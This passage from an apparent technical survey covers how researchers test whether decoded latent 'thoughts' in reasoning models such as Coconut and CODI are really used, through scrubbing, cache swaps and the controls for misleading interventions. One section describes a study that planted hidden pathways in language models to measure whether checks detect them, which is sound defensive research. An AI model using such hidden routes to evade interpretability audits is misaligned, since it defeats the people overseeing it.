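Each replacement activation comes from a real run, but the combination may be unlike anything the model has processed before. The final step in Alice's scrubbed run combines thoughts and a question from three different problems, and accuracy may fall because they are incompatible. A useful control is to mix runs that have the same three numbers but different names and objects. If accuracy falls there too, the mixing itself probably causes some of the original drop.

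Small errors also accumulate. Testing the bracket account meant drawing 42 separate inputs for the head that checks for brackets closing too early, and one misleading input could make the model reject a balanced string. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret, because an account that is nearly right at every position can still score badly overall.

Finding suitable sources can be difficult as well. The procedure requires an exact match on each value, which is easy with a template but often impossible with ordinary GSM8K problems, where few others may share both the structure and the intermediate result. The number of runs is easier to manage. A formula in Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the number of runs *n* that guarantees a margin of error *ε* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*:

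*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

Estimating scrubbed accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 scrubbed runs, and to within 2 points takes about 4,600. Each scrubbed run in Alice's design also needs three source runs. These counts are valid only if researchers choose the number of runs in advance, not if they keep checking the result and stop when it looks good.

### Where scrubbing and interchange interventions disagree

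*Causal Abstraction* describes causal scrubbing in the same formal language as interchange interventions, but the two methods can give different results. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method it compares accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

An interchange intervention usually changes a value and tests whether the model gives the new answer the account predicts, whereas scrubbing preserves the values the account treats as important and tests whether performance stays the same. An account can therefore pass scrubbing even if it includes a value that the model never uses. Suppose an account places the number of remaining red balls in both the third and fifth thoughts, but the model reads only the fifth. Scrubbing will give both thoughts a 5, and the model will answer 13. If, according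 to the account, the model reads the third thought first, an interchange intervention on that thought alone would expose the mistake, because the account would predict 19 but the model would still answer 13. A second scrub that treats the third thought as irrelevant would also expose it.

The two tests disagree in the opposite way when a fourth thought holds the blue balls, because the account then passes the interchange test but fails the scrub. Both tests can also wrongly accept the claim that the third thought holds a "5" when it holds only the starting number, 7, and the number given away, 2, and a later layer subtracts them. This happens because a thought taken from any problem with a difference of 5 gives the same result. To detect the error, the experimenter has to propose a rival account in which the thought holds two separate numbers, then take the 7 and the 2 from different problems.

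Scores from the two methods aren't directly comparable either, because scrubbing usually replaces much more of the model at once. Asiaee found that the amount replaced can matter a lot even within one method. In one test, a simplified model agreed with the original at least 94% of the time when each coordinate had a 20% chance or less of being swapped, but only 67% of the time when the chance was 50%. Similarly, an account of latent reasoning could have a high IIA for each thought but a much lower score under scrubbing, even if both measurements are correct.

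Some evidence suggests that scrubbing scores reflect how accurate a hypothesis is. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on synthetic graphs whose workings they knew. They found that it could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, though it had limitations. A comparable check for latent reasoning would need a model whose builders know what each thought contains.

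## Where in the model is the decoded value carried?

When a latent reasoner is about to answer Alice's problem, it can get the number of red balls she has left in several ways. The current hidden vector may hold the number. The keys and values cached at earlier thoughts may hold it too, since later positions read them through attention. The model may also recompute the number by attending to the cached question. A decoder can therefore read the correct value from one of these places even if the model gets the number it uses in another way.

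Most decoders read hidden vectors. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes these as the most common form of internal latent representation but lists the key-value cache as a separate form. One system it covers, LatentMAS, lets several agents coordinate through a shared cache without exchanging text.

### The Suffix Cache Interchange Test

Ding and colleagues developed the Suffix Cache Interchange Test (SCIT) to find out which route a model uses. In this interchange intervention, the experimenter copies a chosen part of the model's state from a source problem into Alice's run after a given thought. The source problem has 11 red balls left and the same 8 blue balls, so a successful patch changes the answer from 13 to 19.

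The experimenter can copy the cache of the thoughts, the question, or both, and can copy just the keys, just the values, or both. The experimenter can also leave the current hidden vector as it was in Alice's run, copy it with the cache, or copy it alone.

Copying values without keys creates a state that no ordinary run would produce. If copying only the values succeeds, the source's values are enough when the model looks them up with Alice's keys. If copying only the keys fails, the keys can't carry the answer by themselves, but they may still matter in ordinary runs.

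A patch counts as a success when the model gives 19 a higher probability than the other answers on a short list, usually of four. For the most important comparisons, Ding and colleagues also let the model write its answer freely, which is a harder test.

### Values, not hidden vectors, in CODI-GPT2

The clearest results come from a local reproduction of CODI on GPT-2 with six latent thoughts, which Ding and colleagues call CODI-GPT2. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each patch made 19 (or its equivalent) the preferred answer. It combines problems about balls, books and coins, which have the same structure.

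| Copied from the source | After thought 5 | After thought 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector only | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Cache of all thoughts | 70.4 | 100.0 |
| Cache of all thoughts and hidden vector | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cache of the latest thought and hidden vector | 26.7 | 19.6 |

Swapping the cache after the sixth thought always redirects the answer, but swapping the hidden vector at that point has no effect. The hidden vector matters more one step earlier, probably because the model still has to compute the sixth thought from it. On the ball problems, copying only the cached values after the sixth thought redirected every answer, while copying only the cached keys redirected none.

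The effect is concentrated in the ninth and tenth of GPT-2's twelve layers. Values from those two layers redirected 88% to 91% of answers, while values from the last two layers redirected at most 3%. The model also needs the cache from several thoughts. Replacing the three most recent thoughts was enough to redirect at least 98% of answers when the hidden vector was copied as well.

A decoder that reads the sixth hidden vector could therefore be accurate on every problem even though changing that vector has no effect on the answer. Late swaps also failed in the three-layer model that Liang and Pan studied. They took activations from a source problem with a different intermediate value and inserted them into the model's run on a base problem. The answer changed to the source problem's answer in 80.1% of cases when they swapped the first thought, but in only 0.5% when they swapped the fifth,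 perhaps because earlier thoughts had already cached the base problem's keys and values.

### What the cached values contain

The source's answer is 19, so a successful patch doesn't show whether the cache carries the 11, the 19 or something else. To distinguish these, Ding and colleagues use semantic controls, which are sources that share only some of the exact source's numbers. The examples below are illustrative, and the last column gives the percentage of ball problems on which 19 won after the sixth thought.

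| Source | Example | 19 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13 red, gives away 2, 8 blue | 98.8 |
| Same answer only | 16 red, gives away 4, 7 blue | 40.0 |
| Same red balls left and same blue balls | 15 red, gives away 4, 8 blue | 32.5 |
| Same red balls left, different blue balls | 14 red, gives away 3, 5 blue | 17.5 |

If the cache carried a reusable 19, the source with the same answer should have worked. If it carried a reusable 11, both sources with 11 red balls left should have worked. None of them did much better than an unrelated problem, which made the model choose 19 on 35% of pairs in a similar experiment. That figure is high because the model has only a few answers to choose from. When it could write freely, it wrote 19 on 97% of the ball problems with the exact source and on none with the source that had the same number of red balls left and the same number of blue balls.

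Wording made little difference. An exact source about books or coins redirected 99% of the ball problems, so the transfer depends on the numbers.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the cached values are bound to their arithmetic context and don't act as a slot for an intermediate result. Their probe results support this. Linear probes easily recovered the numbers in the question, but only partly recovered the intermediate result and the answer. Moving the cached values along a probe's direction greatly changed the probe's reading, but the intended new answer did not overtake the original one.

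These results are evidence against treating a decoded "11" as a faithful readout, even in the one place where swaps work. The cached values may instead carry the source's starting number, from which the model subtracts the 2 in Alice's question. The exact source in the table would then give 13 − 2 + 8 = 19, and the source that starts with 15 would give 15 − 2 + 8 = 21. Testing this would require swaps for which each explanation predicts a different written answer.

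### Which checkpoint passes both tests

To test whether a part of Alice's cache is necessary, Ding and colleagues use matched corruption. They replace that part with the same part from a random problem with the same wording and a similar range of numbers, then check whether 13 still ranks first.

In CODI-GPT2, corrupting the attention values in the last four layers after the sixth thought left the original answer ranked first on only 21% of problems. Corrupting the keys in those layers, or the values in the first eight, left it ranked first on every problem. For this one checkpoint, there is evidence of both sufficiency and necessity.

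Transfer works equally well in a second GPT-2 model, trained in the style of SIM-CoT. But corruption left the original answer unchanged on 61% of problems, which Ding and colleagues treat as only partial evidence of necessity.

They also trained three new CODI models from different random seeds. All three ranked the correct answer first at least 94% of the time, but values from the ninth and tenth layers redirected only 5% to 14% of answers. Copying the whole cache worked on 87% to 91% of pairs, while copying only the cache of the thoughts or only that of the question worked on at most 43%, so the answer in these models seems to depend on both. The result for CODI-GPT2 therefore describes one trained network rather than CODI as a method.

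### When the question carries the answer

The route can also change with the task. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, copying the cached thoughts redirected every answer on arithmetic problems, while copying the cached question redirected none. The same checkpoint showed the opposite pattern on a task that involved looking up a list entry.

In a matched 8B model, the question's cache carried the answer on arithmetic as well. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in other 8B models they had trained to follow relations, evaluate expressions and filter lists. Copying the question's cache is almost the same as asking a different question, so the change in the answer isn't surprising. The more informative result is that Alice's own thoughts, which stay in the cache, don't change the answer back to 13.

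Two further experiments on the 8B arithmetic problems support this. When the model had to answer before its first latent thought, it still preferred the correct answer on all 32 problems tested. When the experimenters let it finish all six thoughts and then set the thoughts' cached keys and values to zero, it again preferred the correct answer every time. When they zeroed the question's cached keys and values, it preferred the correct answer only 42% of the time.

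A decoder might well find a correct "5" in such a model's thoughts, because each thought can attend to the question. But the answer would not depend on the copy the decoder reads. It is unclear whether the model finishes the calculation while reading the question or returns to the question's numbers later.

This doesn't establish that larger models generally bypass their thoughts. The test used only synthetic problems, and the 1B and 8B models had extra training on those kinds of problem. A 4B model from a different family performed near chance, so Ding and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether it bypasses its thoughts.

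### Swapping one thought and recomputing the rest

SCIT copies a cache built up over several thoughts. An experimenter can instead follow a computation through time by swapping one thought and letting the model recompute every later thought from it. Li and colleagues zeroed single thoughts in Coconut and CODI and let the models recompute the later ones.

Cheng and Zhang (2026) use such swaps in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* to test for graph search. They trained four-layer models from scratch on puzzles like those in ProsQA, with answers three to six links from the start, and tested them on puzzles with up to twelve links. In their bottleneck model, each of six thoughts can draw on the question, but the final answer can draw only on the thoughts. In their full-latent model, as in Coconut, the answer can also draw on the question. They also trained a pause model, which has no recurrence.

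Suppose a puzzle contains the paths *r* → *a* → *b* → A and *s* → *c* → *d* → B, and the model must output whichever of A and B can be reached from *r*. Cheng and Zhang make a twin of the puzzle by swapping the destinations of two links at the same depth. If they swap the first links, *r* leads to *c* and the correct answer becomes B. A model that searches outward from *r* would hold *a* after one link in the original and *c* in the twin. If they insert the thought holding *c* from the twin run into the original run, the recomputed thoughts should continue from *c* to *d* and B, changing the answer from A to B.

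Exchanging the last links instead should leave the search holding *a* and then *b* in both puzzles, so swapping an early thought would change nothing. Only a thought computed after the search passes the exchanged link could redirect the answer.

In the bottleneck model, swaps worked from early steps for shallow exchanges but only at later steps for deep ones. In eight-link puzzles with an exchange at the fourth link, the most effective swap raised the share of answers matching the twin's by about 70 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent model and absent in the pause model.

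Cheng and Zhang call this a soft search because one thought can cover more than one link. A strict loop that followed one link per thought couldn't solve a twelve-link puzzle in six thoughts. Giving the bottleneck model five or seven thoughts barely changed its accuracy. A decoder that assigned the third link to the third thought could therefore misdescribe the steps, even though the model does search.

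The search also uses both the question's cache, which holds the links, and the thought, which records which categories the search has reached. Cheng and Zhang found that one attention head in the last layer picks out a relevant statement mainly by the keys of its first category, then takes the destination mainly from the values of its second category.

This is better evidence of search than the narrowing of probabilities seen in Coconut, since it includes a prediction about when each swap should work. But it doesn't validate decoding any particular category from a thought, because Cheng and Zhang linked thoughts to search steps by comparing patterns of similarity across whole sets of puzzles and did not decode individual categories. Their clearest result also comes from a tiny model whose design forces information through the thoughts. Coconut fine-tuned from GPT-2 answers the ordinary ProsQA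 puzzles equally well without the thoughts.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) tests another latent reasoner on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and locates the effect of latent reasoning in the single transition into the latent phase. Among problems the model had solved with latent reasoning, zeroing the latent state cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, whereas replacing it with a random vector of the same length cut accuracy only to 90.5%. A random vector contains none of the state's content, so the model evidently didn't need that content for most of these problems, although the paper concludes that the latent step does important computation.

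### Does a site stay valid during training?

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested Coconut and CODI throughout training. They changed one statement in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other category became correct. They then measured responsiveness, the share of originally correct answers that changed to the new correct answer.

Between training epochs 11 and 20, the accuracy of Coconut on GPT-2 rose from 73% to 91%, but its responsiveness fell from 70% to 28%. The largest drop came when a third latent thought replaced a third written step, and the same drop occurred with two more training seeds. CODI's responsiveness was very low at every stage, reaching 3.8% at the checkpoint with the best validation score.

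Responsiveness is a property of the whole model, so Jin and colleagues also intervened on the thoughts. The table shows how often Coconut's answer changed when they replaced all its thoughts with noise of the same length, at the first and last checkpoints tested. They trained a separate model for each task, and the two GSM8K tasks use the same problems.

| Task | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
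|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K with two answer options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| GSM8K with open answers | 64.1% | 87.4% |

When another question's thoughts were used instead of noise, the change rate also fell on the two-option version (from 33% to 11%) and rose on the open version (from 89% to 93%). The answer format may therefore affect whether a model comes to depend on its thoughts. But each GSM8K result comes from one training run, and the models started from different chain-of-thought checkpoints, so the format may not be the only cause.

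A swap test suggests that the fall on ProsQA does not reflect the loss of a faithful latent computation. Jin and colleagues exchanged thoughts between each original puzzle and its edited version at epochs 15, 16 and 48. Only 2 of 2,430 answers changed, whether they replaced all the thoughts or just the first two. At epoch 15, Coconut still followed about two thirds of the edits, but it also still wrote out every step after the second. It could follow an edit through the written steps or the question, and the swaps give no evidence that it used its thoughts to do so.

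Delaying the third latent thought by six epochs delayed the drop in responsiveness, which links the drop to replacing written steps. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues trained each thought to predict the first token of the category reached in the step it replaced. Final responsiveness rose from 10% to 30%, and accuracy from 90% to 96%. This training should also make the thoughts easier to read with the logit lens, so researchers would need a new swap test to tell whether the model uses the thoughts more or a decoder reads them better.

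The route the answer takes through the model may also depend on chance early in training. Ding and colleagues trained models with sixteen latent thoughts from different seeds. In one model, the thoughts carried the answer from the earliest checkpoint they examined, while in another equally competent model the question already carried it at that point.

### What to test again after a change

A new training run requires a new search for the carrier, even if the data and training method stay the same. The search can be fairly short. Ding and colleagues first copied keys and values together from each of the thoughts, the question and the whole cache, then tested keys and values separately only where copying both had worked. On 12 combinations of model and task, this led to the same conclusions as their full search, with five interventions per combination instead of nine. The chosen site still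 needs to be tested with the semantic controls, written answers and matched corruption.

Before looking for where a model carries the value on a new task or wording, researchers should check that it can still solve the problems. Ding and colleagues trained a model on relation puzzles in one wording, then tested it on two others. With one, the question's cache still carried the answer. With the other, the model solved only 31 of 48 puzzles, and the team did not look for where the answer was carried.

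A wider range of numbers can also weaken a result. When the ball, book and coin counts in CODI-GPT2's problems reached the hundreds, values from the ninth and tenth layers redirected 59% of answers, compared with about 89% for the original range.

Where the value is carried also depends on the number of thoughts. In a small pilot, Ding and colleagues let runs stop after three, four or five thoughts. Copying only the cached thoughts redirected 27 of 48 answers, copying only the hidden vector redirected 14, and copying both redirected 47. A test that copied only the cache, which was enough after the sixth thought in CODI-GPT2, would have missed much of the effect.

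A decoder's accuracy does not show whether the value's route through the model has changed, so researchers have to repeat the swaps on each new checkpoint and score the decoder on the same source states.

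## When do interventions give the wrong verdict?

An intervention gives a false positive when the answer changes as predicted even though the model doesn't use the decoded value in ordinary runs. It gives a false negative when the answer stays the same even though the model uses the value. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from ordinary language models and small artificial networks, so nobody knows how often these errors occur in tests of latent reasoners.

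### Dormant directions

Swapping one direction changes less than swapping an entire thought, but it isn't necessarily safer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a swap can give a site an influence it never has in ordinary runs.

The effect comes from mixing two kinds of direction. A disconnected direction carries information about the value, but nothing later in the model depends on it, so a swap along it does nothing. A dormant direction can change the output, but ordinary inputs hardly vary along it, so the base and the source nearly match there and a swap again does nothing. A swap along a mixture of the two can change the answer.

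Suppose a site in Alice's run has only two coordinates, and the model takes the 5 it actually uses from somewhere else. The first coordinate holds the number of red balls left, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, but a later layer would add twice its value to the answer. Alice's state is (5, 0), and Ben's, with 11 red balls left, is (11, 0). The experimenter swaps along the unit vector *v* = (1, 1)/√2. Ben's state lies 6/√2 further along *v* than Alice's, so the swap adds

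(6/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (3, 3)

to Alice's state, which becomes (8, 3). The later layer now adds 2 × 3 = 6, and the answer changes from 13 to 19, just as if the site had supplied Ben's 11. A probe on the first coordinate would also read 5 and 11 perfectly. Yet swapping the first coordinate alone, the second alone, or the entire state leaves the answer at 13.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. The model reads about Mary and John, then about John giving something away, and has to name Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues (2023) had traced how certain attention heads pass on which name came first. They found no significant contribution from a nearby feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the order of the names.

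The table shows the average percentage of the correct name's lead over the other name that each patch removed. The lead is the difference between the two names' scores before softmax. Above 100%, the other name scores higher than the correct one. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| Patch | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
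| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work about equally well. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and patching the entire activation slightly strengthens the original answer. The block turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output, and DAS has many disconnected directions to mix in. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

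Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and show that a correct direction can fail the test in the table's second row. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a toy network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units, of which only the third carries the signal. If the input is 1 and the experimenter replaces the third unit's activation with its value for an input of 5, the output becomes 5, as it should. But if the experimenter first removes the part of the third unit's direction that the output weights map to zero, the output is only 1.8, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

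Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A seemingly large change in the scores can mean little. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of that name's lead over the other name, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each remove half the lead could together reverse the answer.

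The toy calculation shows that the second row alone can't establish an illusion. But it doesn't explain the third row, where the patch inserts a state that the block really produces and the answer still doesn't move the right way. Makelov and colleagues mention one alternative explanation, in which the block contains two real signals that normally cancel out and the swap changes only one of them. They consider this implausible because nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. The choice between these explanations matters less for judging a decoder, since under either one the value at that site has no net effect on ordinary answers.

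The same comparison can be made for latent thoughts. Ding and colleagues found that swapping CODI-GPT2's entire hidden vector after the sixth thought redirected no answers. If a researcher ran DAS on that vector and found a direction that did redirect answers, the first explanation to consider would be that the direction is dormant.

### States the model never produces

No ball problem would put the site in the state (8, 3), since the second coordinate is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that interventions routinely create such states. Suppose ordinary states fill a circle of radius *r* around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the origin and so outside the circle. With enough pairs, some combinations will land outside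 the region of ordinary states unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

The paper also measured divergence for three common methods, including Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered states differed from ordinary states by more than ordinary states differ from one another.

Divergence is often harmless. If the next computation multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*, then adding a vector *v* with *Wv* = 0 does not affect the result, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Similarly, if a later layer responds only to a value's sign, an unusually large value has the same effect as an ordinary one of the same sign.

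Whether a divergence leads to a wrong verdict depends on the claim being tested. The swap that changed Alice's stored 7 and 2 to 10 and −1 created an impossible state, since she can't give away −1 balls. That state is still adequate for testing whether a later layer subtracts one number from the other. The result is misleading only if someone concludes from the resulting 19 that the thought had stored the difference.

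The harmful cases are those in which an unnatural state activates a route that ordinary inputs never use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such routes in four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to measure how well researchers can detect them. The planted units become active only when their input exceeds the highest level it reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary behaviour stays the same. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and checked whether the decision reversed.

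Measuring how far the patched state lies from ordinary ones worked badly as a check for false successes. Liu and Chen report the AUROC, here the probability that a success through a planted route gets a higher warning score than a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With distance to the nearest ordinary state as the warning score, the AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. So on pronouns, the false successes tended to be closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones were.

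Their own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. It reruns the patched model while clamping later units to the range they show in ordinary runs that give the same output. If *D* is the lead of the chosen answer after the patch and *D*′ is its lead with the units clamped, then

HPC = max(0, *D* − *D*′) / typical lead in ordinary runs.

Suppose the patched model prefers "she" by 4 points, clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical lead is 6. HPC is then 0.5, meaning that unusual activity contributed support equal to half the typical lead. HPC separated false from genuine successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the planted route pushed individual units out of their normal range. It did much worse when the route was spread over 128 neurons that each stayed within range, and no version of the method was reliable on every model and task.

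DAS is especially prone to this problem because it searches for whatever changes the answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with detectable planted routes, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those routes. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%.

This shows that DAS will use a hidden route if one exists, but ordinary models may have few such routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, DAS could still change the answer when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, and about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. In all of these models, the check could have missed routes that keep every unit within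 its normal range.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

An experimenter can replace the rotation in DAS with any invertible function, perhaps a neural network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on this function, any account of the model's reasoning can achieve perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Their theorem has five assumptions:

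- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has room for the account's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to meeting these conditions. For instance, they prove that the second condition almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights if one ignores rounding.

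The theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can do the arithmetic itself, leaving the model only to output the answer. If Alice's thought differs from the thought for every other problem, the map can identify her problem from it, compute the 5, and store it in a separate coordinate. After Ben's 11 replaces the 5, the map can convert the result into a hidden state that makes the model answer 19. An overly powerful probe fails in the same way.

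The proof shows that such maps exist, but not that they can be learned from a limited number of examples. In practice, Sutter and colleagues often did learn them. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, their most complex map reached over 80% IIA in randomly initialised networks. On the Mary and John task, non-linear maps fitted an account perfectly to untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest sizes can't do the task even after training.

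An account in which the network copies its first input reached only about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear map was not powerful enough. A map learned for the Mary and John task also failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of this freedom and makes the results more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model could do the task, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives another reason to keep the map linear: researchers can then compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

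A linear map can miss a value that the model uses. For example, a thought might store the number of blue balls, and the number of red balls left multiplied by the number of blue balls. Alice's thought holds 8 and 5 × 8 = 40, while Ben's holds 12 and 11 × 12 = 132. To give Alice 11 red balls, the swap would have to change her product to 11 × 8 = 88, and no fixed linear swap can do this for every pair of problems. A non-linear map could divide 40 by 8 to get 5, replace the 5 with 11, and multiply by 8 again. The example is contrived, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies which suggest that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

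The paper's dilemma is that linear maps may miss real variables, while flexible maps may find variables that aren't there. There is no agreed principle for how much complexity a given gain in IIA justifies. Even linear maps aren't a complete safeguard, because the paper's linear maps sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, and a dormant direction can mislead a purely linear search.

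### Backup routes and divided signals

An intervention can give a false negative when the model compensates for the damage. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which disabling one component caused later components that normally do little to become active. In Alice's case, the model might ordinarily read the 5 from its third thought, but go back to the question and subtract 2 from 7 when the experimenter replaces that thought with zeros. The answer would still be 13, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model did not use the thought. Aswal and colleagues raise a similar possibility for latent reasoners that still perform well without their thoughts.

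Inserting Ben's thought may avoid the problem, since an ordinary-looking thought is less likely than a blank one to trigger a backup. The experimenter can also hold the suspected backup components at their activations from the original run. This can prevent a false negative, but it brings back some of the risk of a false positive because it creates a combination of activations the model would never produce.

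A single-site test can also fail when the model spreads a value over several sites. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in the attention heads of one GPT-2 layer. Each head alone gave an IIA of 0%, and the two that earlier research had singled out gave less than 20% together. But a direction in the combined output of the layer's attention reached about 48%, and one in the residual stream just after that layer reached about 70%. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that the layer doesn't carry the information.

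Each head apparently contributes only part of a signal, so changing one doesn't move the output far enough to change the answer. In Liang and Pan's small CODI model, changing one copy of the signal seems to fail because other complete copies outweigh it. IIA is zero in both cases because it counts only whether the answer changes. Changes in the answers' scores can reveal partial contributions, so they are worth reporting alongside IIA despite the objections to them.

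### Interventions too weak to act

An intervention can also fail because the edit wouldn't change the answer wherever it was applied. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) encountered this problem while studying written reasoning in Qwen3.5-4B, in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Their puzzles have several candidate answers, and the model often names wrong candidates before it settles on the right one. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, with chance at 18.6%.

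Han and colleagues tested whether the decoded signals control anything by steering, which means pushing a hidden state in a chosen direction. They pushed each state by 0.4 times its length, along the gradient that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. They required the method to pass a positive control before they interpreted any other result. A push at the point where the model gives its answer should change that answer.

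The push changed none of 400 answers. Testing more problems would hardly have helped, because zero out of 400 already implies a true rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. The software was applying the push, since the same method changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases just before a wrong candidate. Han and colleagues declared the steering experiment uninterpretable, following a rule they had set in advance. Without the control, they could easily have reported that the decoded answer has no influence on the model.

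They then replaced the entire state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. So the state at that layer can influence what the model writes next. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, but Han and colleagues don't conclude that the answer is insensitive to the state, because they hadn't decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none. They also note that the state just before a name has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name, so the success of the swap is not very surprising.

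Ding and colleagues got a similar null result when they pushed cached values in CODI-GPT2, a latent reasoner, along a probe's direction. Swapping those values did redirect the answers, which is a positive control for the site, but it doesn't show that a push of that size along a single direction could change an answer even if the model did store the number along that direction. A fairer test would apply the same push in a network trained to store a number along a known direction.

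Decoders need a similar check before anyone interprets a failure to find a value. Han and colleagues added a signal for the correct answer to the hidden states at different strengths and retrained the probe each time. The probe's accuracy was 97.5% at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. The 22.1% they had observed without the added signal is therefore compatible with a weak signal, and the model might also encode the answer in a very different form from the one they added.

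### Different accounts, same predictions

Even when an intervention works as intended, its result may fit more than one account of the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, showed that many different algorithms can align with the same network, which researchers call non-identifiability.

For example, the toy network from the dispute over dormant directions can be described as copying its input through the third unit, or through a mixture of the first two, with the other contributions cancelling out. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing *x* − *x* + *x*, where the −*x* could cancel either positive *x*. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. They think real models are different, because a rotation there would have to mix activations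 from separate components.

Muratore and Mathis point out that non-identifiability arises partly because IIA uses only the answer that an account predicts after a swap and doesn't check the account's internal variables. They developed a search method that needs no account of the intermediate steps, only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. On a standard benchmark, it located variables about as well as a method trained on the predictions of a full algorithm. A successful search is therefore weak evidence for the particular steps in the algorithm that supplied its predictions.

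Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Alice's thought might store one more than the number of red balls left, with a later layer subtracting the 1. Every swap would give the same answer as before, and a decoder that outputs "5" would still show readers what the model has computed.

A more important rival is the trivial account in which the model outputs the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make a model give the wrong location for a landmark, and trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that any direction found this way fits the trivial account. That account would also explain the swap between Alice's and Ben's problems if both had 8 blue balls, though a better choice of source can settle that case. If two accounts predict the same result for every possible swap, researchers can't use IIA to choose between them and need another reason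 to prefer one, such as simplicity or evidence from inside the computation.

### A control for each failure

The original verdict in the last column is "the model uses the value" for the first three rows, "the model doesn't use the value" for the next three, and "this account is right" for the last.

| Possible failure | Control | Result that supports the original verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant direction | Swap the entire state at the same site | The answer still changes as predicted |
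| Unnatural state | Clamp later units to their ordinary range | The new answer survives |
| Overly flexible map | Repeat the search on an untrained model, and test the map on new kinds of problem | IIA is near chance on the untrained model and high on the new problems |
| Backup route | Hold suspected backup components at their original activations | The answer still doesn't change |
| Value spread over several sites | Swap all the candidate sites together, then leave out one at a time | Even the joint swap has no effect |
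| Intervention too weak | Apply the same edit where researchers know the value controls the output | The edit changes the output there |
| Rival account | Use swaps for which the accounts predict different answers | The answers follow only one account |

It makes sense to check first whether the edit is strong enough, because a null result is uninformative until the edit passes that check. Researchers also need to decide beforehand what counts as passing, as Han and colleagues did, because they may be tempted to excuse a failed control once the main result looks interesting.

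The control for unnatural states is the least dependable of these. Clamping can't reliably detect a route in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen leave that case as an open problem.

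## How can decoders that write free text be tested?

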